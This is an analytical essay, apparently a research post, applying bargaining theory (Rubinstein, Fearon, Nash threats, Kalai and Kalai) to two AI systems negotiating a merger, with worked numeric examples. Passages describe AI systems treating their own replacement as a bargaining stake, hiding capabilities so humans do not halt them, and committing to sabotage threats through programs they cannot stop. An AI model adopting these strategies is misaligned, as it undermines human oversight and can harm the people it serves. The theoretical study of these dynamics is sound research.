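|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 33.3% |
| 0.25 | 6.25% | 20% |

*Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion without alternating offers. In the model, each side chooses how tough to be, and being tougher brings a larger share but makes a breakdown more likely. A side with a larger share has more to lose from a breakdown, so it has less reason to be tough. This pulls two identical parties towards an equal split. A party that is more averse to risk than the other gets less.

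Rasmusen's first example also shows how much both sides could gain if both were more cautious. The equilibrium split is equal, but the chance of a breakdown is 50%, so each party expects only a quarter of the total. In another version of the model, the parties still split equally, but the chance of a breakdown can be arbitrarily small. The two versions differ in how sharply a little extra toughness raises the risk of a breakdown.

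A merger partly compensates B for its smaller share, because a successor with fixed weights insures it against bad luck.

### What would make one AI more patient than another

Rubinstein and his colleagues wrote about people and firms, so applying their results to AI systems is an inference. An AI system could plausibly be impatient because it might be replaced. Suppose that each day A's operators have a 1% chance of replacing it with a system that has other goals, and B's operators have a 2% chance of doing the same to B. The replacement would take over the resources and continue the talks. A deal made after its own replacement is worth nothing to either system, so these chances work like discount rates. B's rate is twice A's, so A's exponent is two thirds and its goal gets 80% of the resources. If the chances were reversed, A's goal would get half.

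The answer is similar if a shutdown instead leaves the surviving system with everything. A would survive two times out of three, so without a deal A's expected utility is 0.667 and B's is 0.333. Nash's rule with that disagreement point gives A's goal 78.6%.

A system that expected its replacement to have the same goals would lose little from being replaced, so it could bargain patiently. This would favour systems whose goals are in little danger, such as those with copies elsewhere that share their goals, or with operators who rarely change a system's goals.

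A system's goal may also determine how much it loses from delay. Starting a year late makes almost no difference to a system that wants as many paperclips as possible by the end of time, but it means complete failure for one that wants to prevent a flood next month. Two very patient systems needn't get equal shares, since only the ratio of their discount rates matters. If A loses a millionth of its utility a year and B two millionths, A's exponent is still two thirds. But even a small shared risk of breakdown would make such differences nearly irrelevant. With a breakdown rate of 1% a day and daily discount rates of 0.01% for A and 0.02% for B, A's exponent is 0.502.

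Thinking faster doesn't by itself make a system more patient, because what it loses from delay usually depends on events in the outside world. But speed can still help, because in the alternating-offers equations a party loses more by refusing an offer if it takes longer to make a counter-offer. If two systems lose value at the same rate but the staple system needs ten times as long to prepare each counter-offer, the paperclip system gets about 91% of the steel. A fast system would therefore want rules that make the other side work out its own counter-offers, and a slow one would want a fixed timetable.

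Each system would also want to seem more patient than it is. The parties in Rubinstein's model agree immediately because each knows how much the other loses from delay. If B can hide a 2% daily risk of replacement, A may have to refuse offers to find out how patient B is, and both lose value in the meantime. By 1989, according to the survey by Binmore and colleagues, economists were studying this kind of private information as a main reason why rational bargainers fail to agree.

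## Predicted conflict as the fallback: would the stronger system get more?

If talks between two AI systems might end in war, and both can predict how the war would go, they can bargain from the forecast instead of fighting. Each system's expected payoff from the war becomes its disagreement payoff, and a deal lets both do better by saving whatever the war would have destroyed. On this argument, relative power sets the shares, and the weights in the merged utility function follow from them. In Alexander's values handshake, for example, the 60–40 mix matches the odds of winning a war.

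### Fearon's bargaining range

The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states ever fight, since war is costly and both sides would prefer the same result without the cost. In his model, A and B dispute something divisible, such as territory, and A's share is x. A war is a lottery in which A wins everything with probability p and otherwise B does. Fighting costs A c_A and costs B c_B, measured on the same scale as the stakes.

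A expects p − c_A from a war, and B expects 1 − p − c_B. A therefore prefers any deal that gives it more than p − c_A to war, and B prefers any deal that gives A less than p + c_B. The deals between these limits make up the bargaining range, which always exists because both costs are positive.

Suppose A has a 0.7 chance of winning a war, fighting would make A lose 0.1 and B lose 0.15 whoever wins, and both value every unit equally. A expects 0.6 from war and B expects 0.15, so both prefer any deal that gives A between 0.6 and 0.85 to war. The range is 0.25 wide, which equals their combined losses from fighting.

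Power determines this range but not the division within it. Nash's rule, with the war payoffs as the disagreement point, splits the saving equally and gives A 0.725. In Fearon's bargaining game, A makes a single demand and B must accept it or fight, so A gets 0.85. If B made the demand, A would get 0.6.

Splitting the saving equally gives A a share of p + (c_B − c_A)/2. This equals A's chance of winning if war would cost both sides the same, and otherwise favours the side with the lower cost. If the costs were 0.3 for A and 0.05 for B, A would get only 0.575 despite having a 0.7 chance of winning.

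The split also depends on the kind of cost. Goldstein (2025), *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, uses a version of the model in which war destroys a fraction of the stakes, whoever wins. If that fraction is 0.2 and A's chance of winning is still 0.7, A expects 0.56 from war and B expects 0.24. An equal split of the 0.2 saved by avoiding war gives A 0.66, which is less than its chance of winning because A would probably have owned whatever the war destroyed.

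Fearon's result requires that the sides can divide the stakes and that neither likes gambling for its own sake. He thought they could usually get around indivisible stakes with side payments or lotteries, and mentioned Mafia families that allocate construction contracts by lot.

### Dividing by the odds of winning

*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) applies similar reasoning to groups with different values that race to build the first artificial general intelligence. In its main example, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them, even if that destroys most habitats. Each side scores 100 if it controls the future and 0 if the other side does.

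If the two sides are equally strong, each expects a score of 50 from the race. But the ecologists may care most about species diversity and large animals. The welfarists could then remove 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists value least, and each side would score about 60.

Tomasik also considered a race that the ecologists would win 80% of the time. For illustration, he assumed that the ecologists' best possible score is 100 minus one hundredth of the square of the welfarists' score. The race gives the ecologists an expected score of 80 and the welfarists 20. Applying Nash's rule to a list of possible deals, he got about 88 for the ecologists and 34 for the welfarists. The rule's exact solution is 88.9 and 33.3.

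This frontier is the same curve as in the running example, with System A replacing the ecologists and System B replacing the welfarists. The method therefore shows what A and B would get if their fallback were a winner-takes-all war in which the fighting used up no resources.

| A's chance of winning | A's resource share under Nash | B's resource share | A's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 28.1% | 71.9% | 0.371 |
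| 0.50 | 63.1% | 36.9% | 0.451 |
| 0.80 | 88.9% | 11.1% | 0.600 |
| 0.95 | 97.8% | 2.2% | 0.773 |

The stronger A is, the more it gets, and its share is always larger than its chance of winning because B is averse to risk. With a 20% chance of winning everything, B would accept as little as 4% of the resources for certain. This risk aversion can therefore leave a weak system with less than half the share its odds alone would suggest.

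Some agents would rather fight than split the resources. Tomasik imagines one that values a happy brain by the square of its size. It would prefer an even chance of getting all the matter in reach to a guaranteed half, because a brain half the size is worth only a quarter as much.

Tomasik concluded that compromises are necessarily weighted by power, and that there seems to be "no way around it". In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, states likewise divide the stakes roughly in proportion to their military strength. But one of Tomasik's examples shows that power isn't the only source of leverage. A paperclip maximizer has twice the power of a staple maximizer, so the two divide the resources two to one. Then someone invents a staple that can hold paperclips inside it. The staple maximizer wouldn't normally bother to include the paperclips, so it can ask for a larger share in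 return for including them.

Suppose each unit of resources spent on these staples also yields half a unit of paperclips. If the fallback is still a war that the paperclip maximizer would win two times out of three, Nash's rule now splits the resources equally. Paperclip output rises from 0.67 to 0.75 and staple output from 0.33 to 0.5. The staple maximizer gets a larger share because spending on staples now also produces paperclips.

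### Arming before a merger

If a forecast of war sets the shares, each system has a reason to improve its odds before the talks. Suppose A and B both value every unit equally, and A can raise its chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.75 by spending 2% of the total stock on weapons. With the war costs of 0.1 and 0.15, A's share rises from 0.725 to 0.775 of the remaining stock, or 0.760 of the original. B has the same incentive. If both spend 2%, the odds return to 0.7, and they divide only 96% of the stock. A then gets 0.696 and B gets 0.264, less than the 0.725 and 0.275 they would get if neither armed.

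Participants in a LessWrong discussion disagreed about whether merging systems would fall into this trap. One expected an arms race in which a system that suspected its neighbour of wanting only paperclips would visibly devote resources to protecting its power supply, the neighbour would respond, and the race might turn into a war. The other replied that both systems can predict the race, the resources it would use and its result, so they can merge at once on the terms it would have produced. In the example, they would agree to 0.725 and keep the 4% that they would have spent on weapons.

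The reply works for weapons the systems could build after they meet, if both predict the same arms race, but not for weapons built earlier. A system that expects to meet rivals one day can't negotiate with them yet, so it may arm in advance to get better terms.

The sceptic also expected the systems to exaggerate their strength, and compared this with North Korea parading wooden missiles. A weaker system might drag out the talks while it grew stronger. The defender also expected deception, but argued that both sides would still want to avoid war.

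The same two people argued about how much a human-friendly AI should concede to a paperclip maximizer that it could destroy. The defender of mergers proposed that if a war would destroy X resources, the friendly AI should merge and let X/2 go to paperclips. Suppose the war would destroy 20% of all resources and the friendly AI is certain to win. It would get 80% by fighting and its rival would get nothing, so it does better by conceding any share below 20%. Conceding 10% gives each system half of the resources saved by avoiding war.

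The proposal fails if victory is uncertain. If the friendly AI has a 0.7 chance of winning, the paperclip maximizer expects 0.24 from war and would reject an offer of 0.1. Splitting the saving from avoiding war equally gives it 0.34. The friendly AI should therefore offer X/2 on top of what its rival expects from war, and X/2 is the whole offer only if the rival expects nothing.

The sceptic objected that the rule would encourage the paperclip maximizer to make its defeat more damaging. A rival that is certain to lose gains half a unit for each extra unit of damage its defeat would cause, so it benefits from building defences that use less than half a unit of its resources per unit of added damage. If the defender is right that systems would include such defences in the forecast, the friendly AI avoids the waste, but it still has to give its rival more because of defences the rival could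 have built.

### Hidden strength

Tomasik pointed out that if forecasts could easily replace fights, animals wouldn't fight either. Two evenly matched bull seals, for example, could split a harem of 100 cows and avoid injury. One possible reason he gives for fighting is that each side estimates its chances differently.

With total war costs of 0.25, the bargaining range disappears if the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1.25. Suppose A puts its own chance of winning at 0.7 and B puts its own at 0.6. A then demands at least 0.6 and B at least 0.45, which is more than there is to divide.

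Fearon followed Harsanyi in arguing that fully rational agents with the same information would make the same estimate of each side's chance of winning. If their estimates differ, at least one of them must know something that the other doesn't, and both could gain by sharing it. Rational sides therefore fight only if something stops them from sharing, and Fearon's explanation is that each has a reason to bluff.

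Uncertainty about the other side's war costs can cause a war even if both sides agree on the odds. Suppose A has a 0.7 chance of winning and a war cost of 0.1, so war is worth 0.6 to A. A doesn't know whether war would cost B 0.15 or only 0.05. B would accept a demand just under 0.75 in either case. A demand just under 0.85 succeeds if B's cost is 0.15 but starts a war if it is 0.05. If A thinks there is a 30% chance that B's cost is 0.05, it expects about 0.775 from the larger demand, which is more than it would get from the safe one. A therefore makes the larger demand and takes a 30% risk of a war that both sides would rather avoid.

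B can't remove the risk by announcing that war would do it little harm, because it would make that claim whether or not it was true. Fearon proved that in a game of this kind, announcements that don't directly affect either side's payoffs leave both A's demand and the risk of war unchanged, unless A chooses its demand at random.

His historical example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put the chances at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew more about its own untested army. The Russians had no reason to believe Japan's claims about its army, and if Japan had explained its war plan to them, the plan would have been less likely to work.

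The defender of mergers on LessWrong thought AIs could solve this problem. If A claims a secret advantage, they could agree on a way to check it, and B could commit in advance to giving A a larger share if the claim proved true. B could do this by building a successor that visibly contains the promise. Others objected that admitting to a secret advantage already reveals something, and that B might have to expose its own secrets to prove its promise. Both sides would need a judge they trusted with everything, which is close to having merged already.

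The defender also suggested that the systems could simulate the war, or fight it in 1% of the universe, and treat the result as binding. But if a secret is valuable enough that a system would rather fight than bargain, the system might also refuse the test. Nobody in the discussion had a formal model to settle the question.

Rational leaders with private information should lower their estimate of their own military chances when an opponent stands firm, but Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders had done so. He suggested that limited reasoning may therefore explain more disagreements about strength than private information does. If so, better reasoners would have fewer such disagreements, but they would still have reasons to bluff. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues more generally that bargaining failures come from strategic incentives, so more capable AI may not remove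 them.

Goldstein expects AI systems and humans to disagree unusually often about the odds of winning a war. AI capabilities are hard to measure, AI systems can behave unpredictably in new situations, and the two sides have no earlier wars to learn from. Most of this would also apply to two AIs of very different design. Two systems built in similar ways could probably predict each other better.

### When power is shifting

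Two systems can agree on their odds of winning a conflict and still fail to make a deal if neither can trust the other to keep it. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back.

Suppose A would win with probability 0.85 if it attacked first, but only 0.55 if B did. With war costs of 0.1 for A and 0.15 for B, A will leave B alone only if it gets at least 0.75, and B will leave A alone only if A gets at most 0.70, so no split satisfies both. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages between states are often this large. He thought they more often raise the risk of war by narrowing the range of splits that both sides prefer to attacking.

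A related problem arises when one side is growing stronger. Suppose A and B divide a new stock of resources every year, and each year's stock counts 90% as much as the one before. A would win a war with probability 0.5 if it started this year and 0.8 if it started next year or later. War would reduce B's payoff by 0.15 of the combined value of all the stocks.

- If B attacks now, it expects 0.5 − 0.15, or 0.35 of the total.
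- If B waits, A can give it at most the whole of the first year's stock, which is 0.1 of the total.
- From the second year, A can hold B down to what a war would then be worth to it, which adds only 0.045.

B therefore attacks, although a permanent equal split would be better for both. A would promise this today, but next year it would have a reason to break the promise. Powell (2006) traced several kinds of bargaining failure to large, rapid shifts in power like this one.

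A merger can take the place of the missing promise. Once the successor exists with fixed weights and both systems have shut down, any strength A would have gained later goes to the successor. A would have to accept terms based on its present odds, but would avoid an attack while it is still vulnerable. If A expected to grow unseen, or thought B couldn't attack, it would do better to wait. Tomasik similarly advises movements that expect to grow to wait, and compares them to startup founders deciding when to sell. Waiting can also backfire, as it did for Groupon, which refused $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that by 2012.

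Building the successor can shift power. If A hands over its data centres before B does, each side's odds of winning a war change partway through the deal. States face the same difficulty when they bargain over strategic territory such as the Golan Heights. Fearon found that this leads to war only if even the smallest possible transfer would shift the odds sharply. Two AIs could therefore reduce the danger by handing over resources in many small, matching instalments, but not if the whole balance of power depended on a single facility.

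### A weaker party that acts for humans

An AI system that acts for human interests might have to bargain with a much stronger system that doesn't. If the weaker system's goal had diminishing returns like B's and it had a 5% chance of winning a conflict, Nash's rule would give it 2.2% of the resources. It would value that share at 0.147, nearly three times the 0.05 it would expect from fighting.

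*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models humans who bargain directly with an AI that doesn't care about them. Their leverage comes from the output the AI would lose without their labour and infrastructure, and from the damage they could do if bargaining failed. Suppose the AI would produce 30% less without humans, and a conflict would destroy another 10% of its full output. It would then concede at most 40% of the resources, or 10% if it no longer needed humans. If it also became so productive that humans could destroy only a negligible part of its output, it would concede almost nothing.

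These limits agree with Fearon's range, in which a side that is certain to win concedes at most its own cost of war. Goldstein restricts his analysis to AI systems of roughly human-level power because the costs of conflict shrink as the power gap widens. He compares a far stronger system to a person who steps on an anthill.

A small share of resources may still be enough to leave humans as well off as they were before AI. In Mohseni's model, they need only 2% if AI makes resources 50 times as productive in human hands. But bargaining guarantees a party only what it would get if the talks failed. A conflict could leave humans with less than they had before AI, so they could gain from a deal and still be worse off than if the AI had never existed.

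The stronger system might also leave humans a share because it cares about them. Mohseni's formula gives the minimum weight it would have to put on human welfare to leave them 2% if it no longer needs humans and they can't impose costs on it. If human welfare runs from 0 to 1 and the resources are worth at most 10 on the same scale to the AI's own goal, that weight is about 0.24. If the resources are worth 100, it is 0.76. So a successor's designers could give human welfare a large weight and humans might still receive very little.

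Mohseni assumes, without proving it, that AI will need humans less and bargain harder as it becomes more capable. If so, humans and any system acting for them should fix the terms early, while they still have leverage. Humans could insist on this by threatening to halt the development of more capable AI. But if they would halt any AI they knew was highly capable, such AIs would have a reason to hide their strength. Under Mohseni's assumptions, even AIs that share human goals would hide it if concealment had small enough drawbacks and they valued continuing to operate enough. The human side might then learn only after the best time to merge had passed that its leverage was gone.

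## Threats chosen to shift the bargain

Two systems that foresee a war can bargain from that forecast, but each may also be able to change what would happen if the talks failed. If System B can commit in advance to some act of sabotage, it moves the fallback from which the bargaining starts, and System A can do the same. Nash extended his theory to such situations in 1953. In this theory, a threat is an action that a party commits to take if there is no agreement, solely to improve its share of the agreement.

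### Nash's two-stage game

In the first stage, each party commits to a threat without knowing the other's. The two threats determine the utility each party would get if they failed to agree, and this pair of utilities becomes the disagreement point. In the second stage, the parties receive the outcome that Nash's original rule selects for that disagreement point.

With a fallback of (0.4, 0.1), Nash's rule gives A's goal 76.8% of the resources. Suppose B commits to raiding A's stores if the talks fail. The raid would cut A's fallback from 0.4 to 0.1, and the effort would cut B's from 0.1 to 0.05. Nash's rule now maximizes (x − 0.1)(√(1 − x) − 0.05), which gives A's goal 68.1%. A's weight falls from 0.509 to 0.470, and B's utility rises from 0.482 to 0.565.

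B got a better deal by threatening a raid, even though the threat made its own fallback worse. The raid never happens, because both systems prefer the deal to the fallback, but the successor keeps the new weights after A and B have shut down.

A and B both want a deal, but their interests conflict over threats. Nash's rule always picks a point on the Pareto frontier, where more for A means less for B, so a threat that helps one system hurts the other. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, call the threat game strictly competitive for this reason. Nash showed that the game has an equilibrium, in which neither system could do better by switching threats, and that all its equilibria lead to the same payoffs. So neither system loses by revealing its equilibrium threat first, because the other's best reply still gives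 it only its equilibrium payoff.

A might answer the raid by committing to cut B's power supply if the talks fail. This would lower B's fallback to 0 and A's by 0.05. The table shows the share of resources that A's goal would get in each case.

| | B makes no threat | B commits to the raid |
|---|---|---|
| A makes no threat | 76.8% | 68.1% |
| A commits to cut B's power | 78.3% | 68.3% |

Each system does better by making its threat, whatever the other does, so both commit to their threats and A's goal gets 68.3%. The fallback is now (0.05, 0), close to ruin for both. A's threat wins back very little because B would have almost nothing left to lose after the raid.

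### Which threats pay

Under Nash's rule, weight times gain is the same for both systems. Before any threats, this product is 0.509 × 0.368 for A and 0.491 × 0.382 for B, both about 0.187.

If the systems kept to that deal after B committed to the raid, A's gain would be larger by 0.3 and B's by 0.05, because each gain is now measured from a worse fallback. The weighted gains would then be 0.340 for A and 0.212 for B. To make them equal again, the outcome has to move along the frontier to a point that is better for B.

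A threat therefore benefits the threatener if the target would lose more than the threatener when it is carried out, with each loss multiplied by that system's weight in the deal the threat is meant to change. For the raid, A's weighted loss would be 0.3 × 0.509, or 0.153, and B's would be 0.05 × 0.491, or 0.025. The next table compares the raid with two other acts that B might threaten, assuming that A makes no threats.

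| B's threat | Fallback (A, B) | A's resource share | A's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.4, 0.1) | 76.8% | 0.509 |
| Raid A's stores | (0.1, 0.05) | 68.1% | 0.470 |
| Destroy everything that both own | (0, 0) | 66.7% | 0.464 |
| Spend all it has on minor sabotage | (0.35, 0) | 78.3% | 0.518 |

The minor sabotage backfires because it would hurt B more than A. Destroying everything would leave B with nothing, but it works better than the raid because A has four times as much to lose. The worse off a system would be without a deal, the less it loses by carrying out its own threats and the less it has to fear from the other side's.

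Threats also change the value of later threats, because they change the weights. After the raid, cutting B's power would make each system lose 0.05. Equal losses would have slightly favoured B at the original weights, but at the new weights, 0.470 and 0.530, B's loss counts for more and A gains from the threat.

### Two hot-dog vendors

The contest over threats is easier to analyse when the parties can pay each other in money that both value linearly. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) gives the example of two hot-dog vendors. Every day, each vendor takes a cart either to the airport, where there are 80 customers, or to the beach, where there are 200. The first vendor makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1. If they go to the same place, they split the customers equally.

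| Vendor 1 goes to | Vendor 2 goes to | Vendor 1 earns | Vendor 2 earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport | Airport | $120 | $40 | $160 |
| Airport | Beach | $240 | $200 | $440 |
| Beach | Airport | $600 | $80 | $680 |
| Beach | Beach | $300 | $100 | $400 |

Each vendor earns more at the beach whatever the other does, so without an agreement they both go there and earn $300 and $100. Going to the beach is also each vendor's best threat, although in other games a party's best threat may be something it would otherwise never do.

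Suppose first that the vendors can make binding agreements but can't pay each other. They can only take turns or toss a coin between the two arrangements in which they separate. Under Nash's rule, they toss a fair coin and get $420 and $140 on average. The egalitarian rule, which equalizes their gains, would give them $360 and $160.

If the vendors can pay each other, the choice of rule no longer matters, because the solutions that Nash, Raiffa and Selten proposed between 1953 and 1960 all give the same answer in games like this one. Vendor 1 goes to the beach and vendor 2 to the airport, and together they earn $680, which is $280 more than they would without a deal. They split the extra $280 equally, so vendor 1, who earns $600, pays vendor 2 $160 to stay away from the beach. That leaves vendor 1 with $440 and vendor 2 with $240.

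Kalai and Kalai call it the coco value, short for cooperative-competitive, because they calculate it by splitting the game into a cooperative game and a competitive game that add up to the original. In the cooperative game, both vendors get the average of their two payoffs in each case. In the competitive game, vendor 1 gets half the difference between the payoffs and vendor 2 loses the same amount.

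| Vendor 1 goes to | Vendor 2 goes to | Cooperative game (each vendor gets) | Competitive game (vendor 2 pays vendor 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport | Airport | $80 | $40 |
| Airport | Beach | $220 | $20 |
| Beach | Airport | $340 | $260 |
| Beach | Beach | $200 | $100 |

The best result in the cooperative game is $340 each. In the competitive game, vendor 1 wants a large payment and vendor 2 wants a small one, so both choose the beach and the payment is $100. Adding the two results gives vendor 1 $440 and vendor 2 $240. The cooperative game determines what the vendors do, and the competitive game determines only how much vendor 2 pays vendor 1.

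This works because an equal split of the surplus gives vendor 1 its fallback plus half of what remains of the $680 after subtracting both fallbacks. That equals $340 plus half the difference between the fallbacks, vendor 1's minus vendor 2's. Vendor 1 can therefore improve its deal only by raising that difference, and vendor 2 only by lowering it. Half the difference is also the amount at stake in the competitive game.

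Suppose vendor 2 could threaten to follow vendor 1 around and give away free hot dogs, which would leave vendor 1 with $60 a day and cost vendor 2 $50 a day. Vendor 2 would never want to do it, but the threat would shrink the difference between their fallbacks from $200 to $110. Vendor 1 would then get $395 and vendor 2 $285. The threat is worth $45 a day to vendor 2 as long as vendor 2 doesn't have to carry it out.

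Kalai and Kalai show that the coco value is the only solution that satisfies five axioms. One of them requires that a player never gets less after gaining an extra strategy. They argue that an arbiter should reward players for revealing more options, or at least not punish them, because this maximizes the total achieved. That is a good argument for options that can raise the total. The free hot dogs don't, but under the same axiom vendor 2 can't lose by inventing them and may profit.

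Kalai and Kalai note that the parties must be neutral towards risk and able to make binding agreements with side payments, so the calculation doesn't apply directly to B. The longer version of the paper, *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011), extends the value to parties with private information, but only about facts that everyone can observe after the game. A weather forecast qualifies, but information about the damage a secret weapon would have done in a war that never took place might not.

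### Weights as prices

Two merging systems may have no resource, such as money, that both value linearly. But the ratio of their weights is an exchange rate for small changes in their utilities, so the weights can serve as prices in an imaginary currency.

The vendors can use this method when they aren't allowed to pay each other. On the frontier between their two good arrangements, vendor 1 gives up $3 for every extra dollar that vendor 2 gets. Suppose a dollar is worth one token in vendor 1's hands and three in vendor 2's. Both arrangements are then worth 840 tokens in total. If both vendors went to the beach, they would earn 300 tokens each, so neither has a competitive advantage. The coco value is therefore 420 tokens each, or $420 for vendor 1 and $140 for vendor 2. The coin toss already gives them these amounts on average, so no tokens have to change hands.

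The tokens don't exist, so the only stable agreement is one where neither system owes any. After the raid threat, an equal split of the resources between A and B fails this test. The weights at that split are 0.414 for A and 0.586 for B. Converting utilities to tokens at those weights, calculating the coco value and converting back gives A a utility of 0.765 and B 0.520. The systems can't reach that pair, since B can have at most 0.485 if A has 0.765. A is owed more than the equal split gives it, so its share has to rise. When 68.1% of the resources go to A's goal, the same calculation returns the utilities that the systems already have, so neither owes any tokens.

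John Harsanyi reached the same result in 1963. Kalai and Kalai note that he described Nash's threat solution in another way and extended it to larger groups, in which coalitions threaten one another. For two systems, the solution consists of an outcome, a pair of threats and a pair of weights, which are related as follows.

- No feasible outcome has a higher weighted sum of utilities than the agreed one.
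- Each system's threat makes its own weighted fallback, minus the other's, as large as it can, given the other's threat.
- Both systems have the same weighted gain.

The systems thus compare the harm their threats would do using the same weights that the successor uses to divide resources. The solution is scale-invariant, like Nash's original rule. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor, presents the Nash solution, the coco value and the Shapley value (a rule for dividing what a group earns) as special cases of one another. In all three, each side's payoff depends on a hypothetical fight in which it tries to maximize its own utility minus its opponent's. Diffractor then looks for rules that would reward threats less.

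A possible fight can affect the shares even if nobody mentions it. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021) expect players who can pay each other to earn the largest total they can and divide it according to their power to threaten, including through threats that remain implicit.

### Would B carry out the raid?

If the talks failed and B had not bound itself to its threat, B would leave A alone, for a utility of 0.1, rather than raid it, for 0.05. A can predict this, so the fallback stays at (0.4, 0.1) and A's goal still gets 76.8%.

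Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, wrote that the distinctive feature of a threat made to shift the bargain is that the party making it has no incentive to carry it out, either before the event or after. The party does have an incentive to commit itself to doing so, because it gains from making the threat, not from carrying it out. The theory of variable threats assumes that parties can make this commitment. Harsanyi and Selten, whom Kalai and Kalai quote, define a variable-threat situation as one in which each player can choose among retaliatory strategies and commit to one.

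In *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game*, Houba and Bolt (1997) replaced Nash's second stage with alternating offers and a risk of breakdown, and also studied a version without commitment. Their results differed from the standard ones, which they could recover only by adding assumptions. This suggests that the standard analysis relied on those assumptions without stating them.

Schelling's essay is largely about how people bind themselves. A buyer who would pay $20,000 for a house could bet a third party $5,000 that he won't pay more than $16,000. Paying more would then leave him worse off than not buying. But the seller might find the third party and offer a small sum to cancel the bet, so such contracts are weaker than they look. A negotiator can also hand the decision to an agent who is rewarded for carrying out the threat and suffers none of the consequences. Or he can give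 up control altogether, for example by visibly carrying explosives that any assault would set off.

Software might commit to a threat more easily than people can. B could start a separate program that raids A unless the merger goes through, and delete its own authority to stop the program. This would affect what A will accept only if A believed the commitment, so A would need a way to verify it. The source-code proofs that the early merger proposals relied on could provide that check, so the technology that makes mergers possible may also make threats credible.

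### A reputation for stubbornness

A small chance that a party is stubborn may work almost as well as a binding commitment. Abreu and Pearce study two parties who interact every day while they bargain. Each day both choose an action and a demand, and either can accept the other's demand at any time, which binds both permanently. Without further assumptions, almost any efficient division can be an equilibrium. They then add a tiny probability that each party is stubborn by nature and will repeat the same action and demand until the other accepts. A rational party can gain by pretending to be stubborn, and each ends up waiting for the other to give in.

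The hot-dog vendors show how the contest works when they can't pay each other. Vendor 1 demands Nash's $420 a day, which would leave vendor 2 with $140. Vendor 2 demands $160, more than its Nash share, which would leave vendor 1 with $360. While they wait, both go to the beach, where vendor 1 earns $300 a day and vendor 2 earns $100.

- Vendor 1 loses $60 for each day that it refuses $360, and it stands to gain another $60 a day if vendor 2 gives in.
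- Vendor 2 loses $40 for each day that it refuses $140, and it stands to gain only $20 a day if vendor 1 gives in.

Vendor 2 will keep waiting only if vendor 1 seems fairly likely to give in soon. In equilibrium, vendor 1's chance of giving in each day is twice the daily interest rate, while vendor 2's equals the interest rate. Each day without a concession is therefore stronger evidence that vendor 1 is stubborn than that vendor 2 is, and vendor 1's reputation for stubbornness grows twice as fast.

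In equilibrium, both reputations must reach certainty at the same moment. Vendor 2's reputation grows more slowly, so it must make up the difference with a high probability of conceding immediately. That probability is 90% if each vendor at first seems 1% likely to be stubborn, and 99% if each seems 0.01% likely.

A party improves its position in this contest by moderating its demand and by choosing an action that hurts the other side without hurting itself too much. The same considerations are behind Nash's threats. Abreu and Pearce prove that as the probability of stubbornness shrinks to zero, both parties' payoffs in every equilibrium approach those of Nash's two-stage game. The result holds even if some stubborn types follow complicated strategies, such as punishing concessions or setting deadlines. Abreu and Pearce conclude in a later paper, *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining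 With Endogenous Threats*, that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in this setting than in Nash's original one.

The result depends on which stubborn types the parties consider possible. Abreu and Pearce assumed that one of these types demands exactly Nash's share, and that every stubborn party truthfully announces its type at the start. Wolitzky (2011) dropped the second assumption, so a party might not be able to tell stubborn types apart immediately. For any set of initial beliefs, he could construct another set, with the same total probability of stubbornness, that allowed almost any efficient division.

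The model also fits best when a party can carry out its threat for a day while it waits, as with going to the beach or blockading a rival's factory. It fits less well when the threat is to destroy everything, because that happens once and ends the talks, so B can't build a reputation for it by doing a little at a time. And if A can read B's source code, B would have to make itself stubborn rather than pretend to be.

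### Racing to commit

B could commit to a demand as well as to what it will do if the talks fail. In Nash's game, the raid gains B about nine percentage points of the resources, because the systems still split the gains from a deal. If B also made an irrevocable demand for 89%, A would have to accept the remaining 11%, since the raid would leave it with 10%. It would no longer matter whether the threat hurts A more than B. Schelling points out that the driver of a new car may successfully threaten to smash an old one, despite having more to lose, as long as the other driver believes the threat.

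The order of moves doesn't affect the choice of threats in Nash's game, but it decides the outcome in one of Schelling's examples. He imagines a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If each side knows what the other would accept, the first to make a firm offer wins. He then supposes that the two sides bargain by letter and that an offer binds its author once signed. Both may then sign incompatible demands before either letter arrives, and neither can withdraw.

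Schelling's idea led to a line of formal models, starting with Vincent Crawford's in 1982. In a recent one, from Pei's *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (2025), two players divide a surplus. Each can stay flexible or pay a small cost to commit to a demand of at least half. Incompatible commitments destroy the surplus. If both stay flexible, they divide it according to the status quo.

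If the two players play only once, neither commits to anything less than the whole surplus. Committing to its existing share or less leaves a player worse off than staying flexible. Once a player knows that the other will never commit to so little, any intermediate demand does worse than sometimes demanding everything and otherwise staying flexible. In equilibrium, either one player takes everything and the other gives in, or both choose at random between demanding everything and staying flexible.

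The random type can waste almost all of the surplus. Suppose the status quo is an equal split, both players value the surplus linearly, and committing uses up 1% of it. Each player then has a 98% chance of committing to demand everything, because committing and staying flexible are equally good only if the other player has a 2% chance of being flexible. Both commit 96% of the time, which destroys the surplus, and each player expects to get 1% of it. The less committing uses up, the more often they destroy the surplus. If it used up 0.1%, they would do so 99.6% of the time.

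Repetition can prevent this if each agreement becomes the status quo for the next. Pei shows that if the players are patient and lose little by committing, there are equilibria in which both commit to exactly half in almost every period. These commitments protect a fair status quo, because a player who stayed flexible would avoid that small loss but risk letting the other take everything, which would then become the precedent. The repeated game also has worse equilibria. The one-shot version is closer to A and B's situation, because they merge only once and have no later periods in which a precedent could matter.

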